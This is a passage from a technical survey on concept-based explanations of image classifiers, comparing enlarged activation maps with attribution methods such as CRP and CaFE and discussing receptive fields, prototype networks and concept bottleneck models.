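Preserving the output shows that FACE's concepts together retain what the network needs, but it doesn't show that each concept's score is right. These results therefore support a narrower claim than the method's name suggests. FACE still ranks its concepts by Sobol index, and its evidence for the ranking comes from deletion and insertion, which Kumar and Ahuja reject. Their benchmark doesn't include FACE, but it does include ConceptSHAP, whose importances failed to reproduce the output even though it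 had already trained its concepts to preserve accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues also didn't test whether people can interpret FACE's concepts. Even exact contributions would not settle that, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note about their own network.

How necessary the extra term is also remains uncertain. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the names of the concepts in advance and leaves the prediction out of the training objective. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates where each one appears. The method, LAD, then learns only the directions that best rebuild the activations from these estimates. On 500 ImageNet classes, the rebuilt activations preserved every top prediction. LAD scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion, compared with 0.952 and 0.939 for FACE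 and 0.918 and 0.808 for CRAFT.

LAD's figures list the named concepts for a single image with a percentage for each. The percentage is the size of the concept's part in the rebuilt activations, divided by the total over all concepts:

$$\hat c_i=\frac{\|z_i\|\,\|d_i\|}{\sum_j\|z_j\|\,\|d_j\|},$$

where $z_i$ now holds the concept's amounts at all positions. The class weights $w_k$ do not appear in the formula, so the percentage measures a share of the rebuilt activations and not a share of the logit. It can therefore mislead in the same way as the earlier ranking that put concept A above concept B.

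## Why an enlarged activation map can point to the wrong place

Most figures show the photograph with a coloured patch on it next to the concept's score. The most common way to make the patch is to enlarge the concept's activation map to the size of the photograph and overlay it. This is quick because it uses only values the network has already computed. But it assumes that each value in the map depends on the pixels directly beneath it, which is often false in deep networks.

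### The procedure and its resolution

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) describes the procedure for concepts that have a direction. The steps below include small additions for other kinds of concept.

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the grid $E$ of activations at the chosen layer, with $d$ numbers at each position.
2. At each position $p$, compute the concept's value $F_p=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} c_k E_{p,k}$, where $c$ is the concept's direction. For an SAE or a factorisation, use the concept's amount at that position instead.
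3. Enlarge $F$ to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid positions with intermediate values.
4. Lay the result over the photograph as colour, or keep only the highest values (the top 5%, say) and cut out the rectangle around them.

A vision transformer has no grid of filter outputs, but its patches come from a grid over the image. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) rearrange the output of the transformer ViT-B/16 into rows and columns and treat it as an activation map.

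For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last activation grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the enlarged map, or 2% of the picture. ViT-B/16 has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5%. Interpolation hides how coarse these grids are. A smooth blob that seems to follow the rim of a wheel comes from only 49 or 196 numbers, and any match with the rim at a scale finer than one cell is coincidental.

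### How far a cell can reach in a convolutional network

Coarseness would be a minor fault if each cell depended only on its own square. In a convolutional network, though, a value in the second layer depends on several values in the first, each of which depends on several pixels. The region that can influence a value therefore grows with depth. This region is the value's receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels:

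$$r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves between outputs. Two layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 give a width of $1+2+2=5$ pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, its outputs lie two pixels apart and the width is $1+2+2\cdot2=7$ pixels.

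Applied to the original ResNet-50, the formula gives these widths at the ends of its four stages:

| Grid | Square a cell covers when enlarged | Region it can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 pixels | 35 × 35 pixels |
| 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 99 × 99 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 291 × 291 |
| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 483 × 483 |

The last region is more than twice as wide as the photograph, so even a corner cell of the 7 by 7 grid can depend on every pixel.

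An internal value can depend on any pixel in its receptive field, but Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) show in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels near the centre have much more influence. They measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the internal value with respect to that pixel. A pixel at the centre affects the value through many paths across the layers, and a pixel at the edge through very few. With two layers of three-wide filters whose weights all equal 1, the five pixels in a row have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. As layers are added, these counts approach a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$ for $n$ layers of width $k$. Twenty such three-wide layers have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence falls on the middle 15.

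The full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective field grows only with the square root of that number, so it fills a smaller share of the full field as networks get deeper. This is the best theoretical argument for enlarged maps, because it means that most of the influence on a cell comes from near its own square. But the proof covers simplified networks, and Luo and colleagues also report that the effective field grows during training. The derivative also depends on the photograph, so a bell shape on average doesn't guarantee that the evidence is central in the picture a paper prints.

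### Mixing by attention

In a transformer, distance gives no such protection. An attention layer updates the list of numbers $h_p$ for patch $p$ roughly as

$$h_p' = h_p+\sum_q a_{pq}\,V h_q ,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{pq}$ are positive and add up to 1 over all patches $q$. Any patch can get a large weight, however far away it is, so every patch can depend on the whole picture after a single layer.

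A small example shows how a map can peak in the wrong place. Suppose that no patch contains a concept before the layer, and that only a patch showing spilled pills can pass it on, with 5 units of the concept in its $Vh_q$. A patch of bare floor that attends to the pills patch with weight 0.8 receives 4 units, while the pills patch receives only 1 if it attends to itself with weight 0.2. The enlarged map is then brightest on the floor, although all the evidence came from the pills. The "Despair" concept of Han and colleagues follows this pattern, and their measurements suggest that the pattern occurs in a minority of cases but is not rare.

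A patch's activation vector also doesn't always describe that patch's part of the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in large vision transformers, about 2% of patches had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches mostly lay in uniform background, where a patch adds little information to what its neighbours already contain. Linear probes recovered less about a patch's position and pixels from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but more about the class of the whole picture. The network had apparently reused these patches to store information about the whole picture. When the researchers trained the network with a few extra vectors that belong to no patch, called register tokens, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. In a model without registers, a concept whose activation peaks on empty sky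 may therefore describe the entire scene.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks give the clearest measurements because their concept scores are exact and only the location of each score in the picture is uncertain. Such a network learns reference vectors, called prototypes, and replaces each one with the activation vector at one position of a training photograph. For a new photograph, it compares every position with every prototype, keeps each prototype's highest similarity and uses these similarities to classify the photograph. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, takes a weighted sum of them, while ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree. The explanation places a patch of the new photograph beside a patch of the training photograph to show that "this looks like that".

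ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both find the patches by enlarging the similarity map. ProtoPNet enlarges the whole map and crops around the top 5% of values, while ProtoTree first sets every cell except the highest to zero. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

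They tested the patches by deletion. They painted the highest-ranked pixels black in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the picture, and recorded how much of the similarity remained at the original position. For comparison they ranked pixels at random, and also with PRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that traces the similarity score back to the pixels. These are the average remaining shares for the prototypes in their own training photographs, with a ResNet-50 supplying the activations (lower is better):

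| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | Traced map (PRP) | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than chance. Deleting the areas its traced maps marked also left most of the similarity in place, probably because the evidence covers a larger area. Bringing the similarity below a fifth required deleting about 7% of the picture, compared with less than 2% for ProtoPNet. On the cropped birds, the enlarged map did nearly as well as tracing. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the bird fills so much of a cropped picture that a misplaced patch still lands on it.

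The error can change what a reader concludes about the classifier. Enlarged maps placed 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes on the background, meaning that less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird. Traced maps placed only one prototype (0.5%) there. An auditor using the enlarged maps would have wrongly concluded that the network recognised birds by background objects such as branches. Imprecise patches can also hide a real dependence on an artefact such as a watermark. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which this happened with ProtoPNet.

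Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, left the highlighted patch alone and changed everything else. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the most active prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. An optimisation procedure then altered only the pixels outside the box, within a fixed limit, to push the prototype's activation down. If the box contained all the evidence, the activation couldn't move. With a ResNet-34 supplying the activations, the results were:

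| Network | Activation lost | Change in the box's location | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% → 75.8% |

The change in location is 1 minus the fraction of the old and new boxes' combined area where they overlap. ProtoPool and TesNet are later variants of ProtoPNet.

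These alterations are designed to disrupt the activation, so the figures show how much the surroundings can affect it. The surroundings in an ordinary photograph may affect it less. The figures also differ widely between model designs. In TesNet, the size of the activation depends almost entirely on what is inside the box, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is because TesNet measures similarity by projection instead of distance. Training can also reduce the effect of the surroundings. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise, ProtoPNet's loss of activation fell from 23.7% to 5.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly. Adding a penalty for differences between the similarity maps of the full picture and of the highlighted region alone reduced the loss of activation to 1.7%.

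The type of network doesn't reliably predict how local the evidence is. Sacha and colleagues found that ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its activation with VGG16, an older convolutional network, which they attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the evidence covered a larger area with VGG19, a similar network, than with ResNet-50. The two tests differ in several ways, but together they are a reason to measure locality on the model used in the figure.

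Even a correctly placed patch can mislead readers about what the network matched there. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched a bird's stomach better than its head, while the classification stayed correct. They placed the noise inside the relevant patches, so the evidence did not lie elsewhere. In a second experiment, they compressed the training pictures of half the bird species as low-quality JPEGs. Similarity scores for those species then dropped sharply on uncompressed test pictures that looked the same to people. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, which a highlighted rectangle could not have shown.

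### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from them. Most research on these models uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes and the positions of body parts. A figure that places "curved beak" on the beak implies that the model used that part of the image to score the concept.

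Aysel and colleagues enlarged the activation maps of one kind of bottleneck model and found that many covered the whole bird or the wrong part. We can't tell from this result alone whether the model used the wrong region, or used the right one and stored the result in another cell. ProtoTree's maps suggest that the second can happen.

Removing the part from the photograph avoids the ambiguity, because it needs no map. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the box around each concept's part and compared the concept's score before and after. According to the summary in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), the scores kept 87–90% of their value in models that learn concepts without human labels. This figure probably understates the drop somewhat, because Jeon and colleagues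 first squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, where a large raw score can change a good deal with little change in the squeezed score.

Saralajew and colleagues' own audit controlled the receptive field directly. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each position depends on a patch of fixed size and on nothing else, and trained them to predict the concepts. They then trained a simple linear classifier to name the species from the concept scores alone:

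| Network | Patch width | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

A classifier given the human annotations of each photograph reached only about 37%. The ResNet-50's concept scores therefore contain much more information about the species than the annotated concepts do, and most of it disappears when each score has to come from a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues caution that swapping the network changes more than the receptive field. Still, the steady decline is hard to reconcile with a figure that shows each ResNet-50 concept confined to its own body part.

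With BagNet-33, the position of a concept's peak identifies the 33-pixel patch that produced the score, which makes it possible to check whether the evidence lay on the right part of the bird. The audit counted a peak as correct if its distance from the annotated part was at most 15% of the bird's size (the diagonal of its bounding box). Head concepts passed in 80% of cases and body concepts in 18%. The model was predicting many body, wing and tail concepts from the head, because the usual CUB labels assign the same concepts to every photograph of a species and a network that recognises the species by its head can infer the rest. With labels made separately for each photograph, the rates were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

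The second failure needs a different remedy because the error is in the concept's name. In BagNet-33, a map of "wing colour" that peaks on the head is accurate, even though it looks wrong. Moving the highlighted area to the wing would make the figure more plausible but less faithful.

The audit also blurred body parts in a concept embedding model, a bottleneck model that stores a vector for each concept alongside its score. Blurring the part a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random region did. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In this model, neither the score nor a map of it would show what the prediction depended on.

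### When an enlarged map is enough, and what its caption can claim

Enlarged maps have two advantages. One forward pass through the network produces the maps for every concept in a layer, while tracing needs at least one additional backward pass for each concept. With an SAE of many thousands of concepts, that difference limits how many an author can practically browse. The maps also show the position at which an activation sits. Anyone studying where a transformer stores information about the whole scene needs that position, even if the evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

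An enlarged activation map can show where the evidence is if each activation depends only on a small region of the image. In BagNets, that region is never larger than one patch. In an ordinary convolutional network, earlier layers come closer to this than later ones. For example, a cell of the 56 by 56 grid in ResNet-50 can depend on a region at most 35 pixels wide. However, these earlier layers mostly contain simpler patterns, such as edges and textures.

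CRAFT runs its crops through the network on their own, so whatever activates a concept in a crop must be inside it. If an author instead cuts out a patch after the network has processed the whole photograph, the activation may depend on something outside the patch. Running the patch through the network alone is a quick check. If the concept stays active, the patch is sufficient to activate it, although other parts of the photograph might still have contributed to the original activation.

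Without such a check, a caption should describe the activation without claiming what caused it. For example, it could read, "Activation of concept 212 in layer 10, enlarged from a 14 × 14 grid. Colour shows the location of the activation, not which pixels caused it." Phrases such as "the model detects the wheel here" or "evidence for the wheel" claim more than the map supports. The caption also can't say that the coloured region raised the score for "school bus", because the map shows activations, not contributions to the score. If the authors have measured how much the activation changes when they alter pixels outside the region, the caption can make the stronger claim about location and give that number.

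## Tracing a concept back to the pixels that caused it

An enlarged activation map shows the position of an activation, which may be far from the pixels that caused it. To find those pixels, researchers apply a pixel-attribution method to the concept's activation as if it were the model's output. The method needs a single number to explain, so they either pick one position or add up the activations at all positions. The method then needs only the layers below the concept, and researchers can use an ordinary trained network without changing it.

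The analyst also has to decide whether to explain the activation of "wheel" or the part of the "school bus" logit that passes through "wheel". The two can trace back to different pixels.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, explains the part of the logit that passes through a concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit back through the network one layer at a time. The amount a unit holds during this process is its relevance.

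Take a unit $j$ that receives $q_{ij}=a_i w_{ij}$ from each unit $i$ below it, where $a_i$ is the lower unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The sum of these inputs is $q_j=\sum_i q_{ij}$. On the way back, unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ in the same proportions, and each lower unit adds up what it receives:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{q_{ij}}{q_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

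The fractions $q_{ij}/q_j$ add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers, and the pixel scores add up to the logit. (This leaves out the constants that many layers add, which take a share of the relevance if the rule includes them.)

CRP adds one step to the backward pass. At the concept's layer, it sets the relevance of every other concept to zero and continues downwards with what is left. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each filter in a convolutional layer stands for one concept, so CRP keeps the relevance in one filter's whole grid and sets the other filters' relevance to zero. The result is a map of the pixels that affected this logit through this concept.

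Concepts A and B from the earlier example can serve as a two-layer network. A has an activation of 10 and contributes 1 to the logit, and B has an activation of 2 and contributes 6. Suppose the picture has only three patches, and they supply the two activations as follows:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied to A's activation | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Supplied to B's activation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
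| Relevance through A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Relevance through B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 7 |

To get B's row, CRP blanks A and divides B's relevance of 6 in the proportions 0.5 to 1.5. Because relevance is conserved, the row adds up to 6, so the total of a concept's map is also its contribution score. Adding the rows for A and B gives the ordinary heatmap, which no longer separates the two concepts.

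The same numbers allow a comparison within one part of the picture. For a region $\mathcal I$, CRP adds up the concept's relevance over the pixels inside it:

$$R_{\mathcal I}(\text{concept})=\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}R_i(\text{concept}).$$

In patch 1, B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.6, although the patch supplied twelve times as much to A's activation as to B's.

Achtibat and colleagues use these regional sums to draw a "concept atlas". They divide the photograph into segments of similar pixels and label each with its most relevant concept. In their atlas of a northern flicker, the "red spot" concept from the head also ranks second in the tail feathers, which contain an easily overlooked red stripe. An atlas can mislead if it shows only the top concept in each segment. In the example, patch 3 would be labeled "A" as prominently as patch 2 is labeled "B", even though patch 3 contributes only 0.4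 to the logit of 7.

Summing relevance over a region can also help to find a fault. In a photograph that a network had correctly classified as a safe, the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the filters by their relevance inside the band and found that the most relevant ones responded to thin white strokes, like those in written characters. They then set the 20 most relevant filters to zero one after another and found that the watermark helped the prediction but did not decide it. One of these filters, number 361, was also relevant to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but in other classes the network used it to detect a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. Removing the filter would therefore damage predictions that use it legitimately.

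### Getting gradients through CRAFT's factorisation

CRP assumes that the concept is already a unit in the network. An SAE concept is nearly as convenient, because the encoder that computes it is one more layer to trace through. CRAFT's concepts are harder to trace. For each new image, CRAFT finds the amounts $z$ by solving

$$\min_{z\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|a-zD\|^2$$

with an iterative solver, and no simple formula gives $z$ in terms of the activations $a$. But most attribution methods need to know how $z$ changes when $a$ changes.

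A standard shortcut is the pseudo-inverse, which solves the same problem without requiring $z\ge0$. Fel and colleagues reject it because dropping that requirement changes the answer. Suppose a layer has two activations and two concepts, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. For the activations $(0,1)$, the unrestricted solution is −0.75 of the first concept and 1.25 of the second. CRAFT doesn't allow negative amounts, so its solution is 0 and 0.8. If the first activation then rises slightly, the amount of the second concept stays the same in the unrestricted solution, but in CRAFT's solution it rises by 0.6 times the increase. A map based on the pseudo-inverse would therefore explain amounts that CRAFT never computed.

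Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which gets the derivative from the conditions that any solution must satisfy. Each concept gets an extra number $u_i\ge0$, which is positive only if the ban on negative amounts is holding that concept at zero. At the solution,

$$(zD-a)D^{\mathsf T}-u=0,\qquad z_i u_i=0\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Call the left-hand sides of these equations $F(z,u,a)$. If $a$ changes a little, $z$ and $u$ have to change so that $F$ stays at zero. This gives a system of linear equations for the unknown derivatives:

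$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial(z,u)}\;\frac{\partial(z,u)}{\partial a}=-\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

The derivatives depend only on the final solution, so the computer doesn't have to work back through the solver's iterations. Fel and colleagues solve the system with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids computing a large inverse matrix. They then use the chain rule to combine $\partial z/\partial a$ with the network's derivatives, which gives $\partial z/\partial x$, the effect of each pixel on each concept. They repeat the backward calculation for each concept.

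Implicit differentiation gives the correct gradient for a fixed list of concepts, but another method has to turn that gradient into a map. Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM for the map in their main illustration, although it can colour places that had no effect on the concept. Their approach works with any other gradient method. It also works with methods that mask parts of the image and need no gradient, because CRAFT can solve for $z$ again after each change.

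The factorisation has two further limits. A concept that the constraint holds firmly at zero has a gradient of zero, so its gradient map is blank and can't show what would have activated it. The factorisation may also have more than one solution, so another run could find different concepts and produce different maps. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but can't guarantee this.

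### CaFE: which patches drive an SAE concept

Because of the mixing by attention, tracing matters most in transformers. Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) for SAE concepts in a transformer. For an image $I$ and a concept with activation $z_k(I)$, they define the effective receptive field as the set of patches $p$ with their attribution scores:

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I)=\{(p,\;A(p\mid z_k,I)) : p\in I\}.$$

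The definition does not specify the attribution method $A$. Han and colleagues tried plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP. KernelSHAP hides random groups of patches and fits a weighted sum to the resulting activations. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers with rules for passing relevance back through the attention layers.

The experiments used a separate SAE for each layer of ViT-L/14, CLIP's image encoder, each trained on 500 million patches. In an insertion test, adding patches in order of their traced scores restored the concept's activation faster than adding them in order of activation, and AttnLRP restored it fastest. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for concepts whose activation was already in the right place.

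An insertion test shows whether the marked patches are enough to activate the concept, but not whether they are necessary. A deletion test would normally check that, but Han and colleagues explain in a poster that they left out its results because removing the patches at the selected location immediately set the activation to zero, which gave every method the same score. The evidence for CaFE therefore covers only whether the patches are enough, and the word "causal" in its name is somewhat stronger than the test supports.

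Tracing is needed more in the higher layers. Below layer 9, Han and colleagues found very few concepts whose activation didn't match their traced map, and all of these activate only at the class token. The proportion of mismatches rose steeply in the higher layers and peaked in layer 22, where the earlier count of about 14 in 100 comes from. Han and colleagues counted by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective.

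Concepts at the class token have no activation map to enlarge, so they need tracing whatever their layer. Han and colleagues show traced examples of concepts they named "white-brown fur" (layer 5), "glowing beige" (layer 9) and "low resolution" (layer 22).

Tracing can also change a concept's name. A reader would probably have called one concept "open mouth" because it activated on roaring animals. Han and colleagues concluded from its traced maps that it activates only when eyes and a nose appear together. They likewise say that "Despair", the concept with the spilled pills, activates only if a frowning face is also present.

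But a map alone can't establish that a concept needs two things together. Integrated gradients can split the credit evenly between them, as with the eye and the beak earlier, but a concept that adds equal amounts for eyes and for a nose would get the same map. To tell the two cases apart, one has to show the network the eyes alone and the nose alone and see whether the concept activates.

### The receptive field of a single image

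The same three researchers extended CaFE the following year in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They call the effective receptive field "instance-specific" to distinguish it from the average bell-shaped field that Luo and colleagues measured. They also drop the strong reading of "causal", stating that they don't claim formal causal identification.

An activation map would hardly reveal some of the concepts in their examples. One concept in layer 22 peaked in seemingly arbitrary places. But the traced maps marked three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, and the researchers named the concept "Three".

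For convolutional networks they use a different rule, which divides up a whole activation vector rather than a single number. The vector $v_j$ at position $j$ is a sum of parts $\hat v_{i\to j}$, one from each position $i$ in the layer below. Each part gets a share according to how far it points in the direction of the total:

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\hat v_{i\to j}\cdot v_j}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

If $v_j=(3,4)$ is the sum of $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the shares are $9/25=0.36$ and $16/25=0.64$, and shares always add up to 1. Repeating the division down to the pixels gives the vector's receptive field.

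That field is the same for everything stored in the vector. If "fur" and "brown" are both present at one position, this rule gives them the same map, so it can't show that they depend on different pixels. CRP and CaFE can separate them because each starts from a single concept.

Another weakness of the transformer version is how it reduces each patch to one number. AttnLRP gives each patch a vector of positive and negative scores, and where Kim, Han and Kwak need a single number, they use the vector's L2 norm, which is never negative. A patch with scores of 3 and −3, which cancel out, gets $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$, the same as a patch with 3 and 3. The resulting map shows which patches were involved, but not whether they raised or lowered the activation, and its values no longer add up to the activation.

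### Presence maps and contribution maps

CaFE traces an activation whether or not the model uses it for its decision, while CRP traces only the part that contributes to a chosen logit. The two maps differ in shape when later layers weight some positions more than others. For example, if "wheel" is equally active on a bus and on a parked bicycle, but the later layers use only the activation on the bus, the CaFE map covers both vehicles and the CRP map covers only the bus.

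Vanian and colleagues draw both kinds of map for their deepfake detector. Their presence map is an enlarged yes-or-no grid that marks each position $p$ where the activation vector $x_p$ passes the concept's threshold, $w_i^{\mathsf T}x_p-b_i>0$. To make their contribution map, they start with the image's logit, subtract the logit for an artificial set of activations in which every concept sits exactly at its threshold, and divide the difference among the concepts and positions. A positive value means that the concept raised the logit compared with this neutral state.

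Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the two maps. One of the 16 concepts pushes the detector towards "fake" and lies mostly on the neck, so Vanian and colleagues named it "fake-neck". It was present in 97% of the genuine test images and in 98% or more of the images from each type of forgery. A figure that marked "fake-neck" on a genuine portrait would look like evidence of manipulation, but the concept's presence alone is very weak evidence because it is almost as common in genuine images as in forged ones.

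Filters that respond to nearly the same things can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters that activate on buttons and keys and have similar activation maps. For a remote control, two filters for round buttons had positive relevance, a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a laptop the pattern was almost reversed. The network was using the differences between the filters to separate the two classes, but the activation maps alone would have suggested that all four detected the same thing.

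To show that their concepts matter, Vanian and colleagues transplanted the concept amounts of one image into the activations of another. In 87% of cases, the detector then gave the same answer as for the image that supplied the concepts. This supports the link between the concepts and the output, but it is little evidence for the link between the pixels and the concepts. Both of their maps divide up the grid of a late layer and enlarge it, so they can misplace the evidence, as any enlarged map can. A contribution map that runs from the logit back to the pixels, like CRP's, covers both links.

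### The choice of target

So far the number to be explained has been an activation or a share of a logit. For a concept defined with labelled examples, it is often the similarity between the image's activation vectors and the concept's direction. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that explaining a different number gives better maps.

Concept activations in transformers are noisy. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the activation maps for "animal" and "person" both highlight the dog, although there is no person in the picture. Only the very highest activations, called SuperActivators, reliably indicated that a concept was present. One test used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and concepts from a Llama model that accepts both images and text. Judging by the highest activation alone gave an F1 score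 of 0.83, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms, while averaging over all patches gave 0.67. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of the genuine activations passed.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to attention. They prove that gaps between activations grow from layer to layer for a simplified attention layer that reads and writes along the concept's direction. Under suitable conditions, the gaps among the highest activations grow fastest.

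For the maps, they replaced the concept's general direction $v_c$ with a target made for each image, the average activation vector of the SuperActivators in that image:

$$\mu_c(x)=\frac{1}{|Z_c(x)|}\sum_{z\in Z_c(x)} z,$$

where $Z_c(x)$ is the set of those vectors. Nine attribution methods then explained how similar the image's vectors were, on average, to one target or the other. With the local target, all nine matched or improved on their agreement with the human outlines in COCO, and all nine did better on insertion and deletion. In one kitchen scene, the map for the general "person" direction spread over jars and pans, and the map for the local target concentrated on the person.

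The gain in accuracy measures agreement with human outlines, which is a form of plausibility. If the network uses jars and pans as evidence for a person, the tidier map hides a real dependence. The insertion and deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly, but they record changes in the target's own score, so the tests differ somewhat between the two kinds of map. Part of the improvement may come from a target whose score is easier to change.

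With the local target, the map shows which pixels make the image resemble its own strongest "person" patches. This is close to explaining the concept "person" but not identical, because those patches may also contain a blue shirt and indoor lighting, which become part of their average vector. The comparison covered only images that contained the concept and had at least one SuperActivator, so it didn't test maps for false alarms like the person in the car mirror.

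### Different rules, different maps

Even with the model, the image and the target fixed, the map still depends on the attribution rule. Suppose concept B's activation of 2 now comes from three patches with pixel values of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 3 and −0.5. The patches supply 1, 3 and −2, and four common rules divide the activation like this:

| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
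| Basic relevance rule, or integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Relevance rule that counts only positive terms | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

The first two rows both add up to the activation, but only the first shows that patch 3 lowered it. In the last row, patch 2 gets nothing because its pixel value equals the baseline, although it supplied most of the activation. (The row adds up to −1 because the concept's activation at the baseline would be 3.) All the rows are calculated correctly, but their rules measure slightly different things, so readers have to guess what a figure shows if it doesn't name its rule.

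The basic relevance rule is also unstable when large inputs nearly cancel. If two patches supply 5 and −4.9, the activation is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. The total is still correct, but the map shows two large opposing effects. Practical versions of relevance propagation modify the rule to avoid this, which introduces further choices.

In real models the differences are large enough to matter. Goldberg and colleagues compared nine methods with the same general target on COCO, and the methods' F1 scores against the human outlines ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. No single rule is best everywhere. When Kim, Han and Kwak traced SAE concepts to patches, AttnLRP did best, with integrated gradients close behind. But when they traced concepts in one layer of a ResNet-50 to concepts in an earlier layer, integrated gradients beat all the alternatives they tried. Authors can choose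 the rule that does best on an insertion test for their model, but that test also depends on an unrealistic, mostly blank picture. Exact tracing requires a network whose own arithmetic determines each pixel's share, like the one Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built.

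## Models built so that the contributions add up exactly

With an ordinary network, whoever draws the map also chooses the attribution rule. FaCT, the network of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, fixes the rule in advance by limiting the operations the network can perform. For any one image, each layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs with no added constant, so a logit or a concept's activation can be split into contributions that add up to it exactly. FaCT uses B-cos layers in place of ordinary linear layers and places an SAE between two of them, so the layers above the SAE receive only its concepts.

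### The B-cos layer

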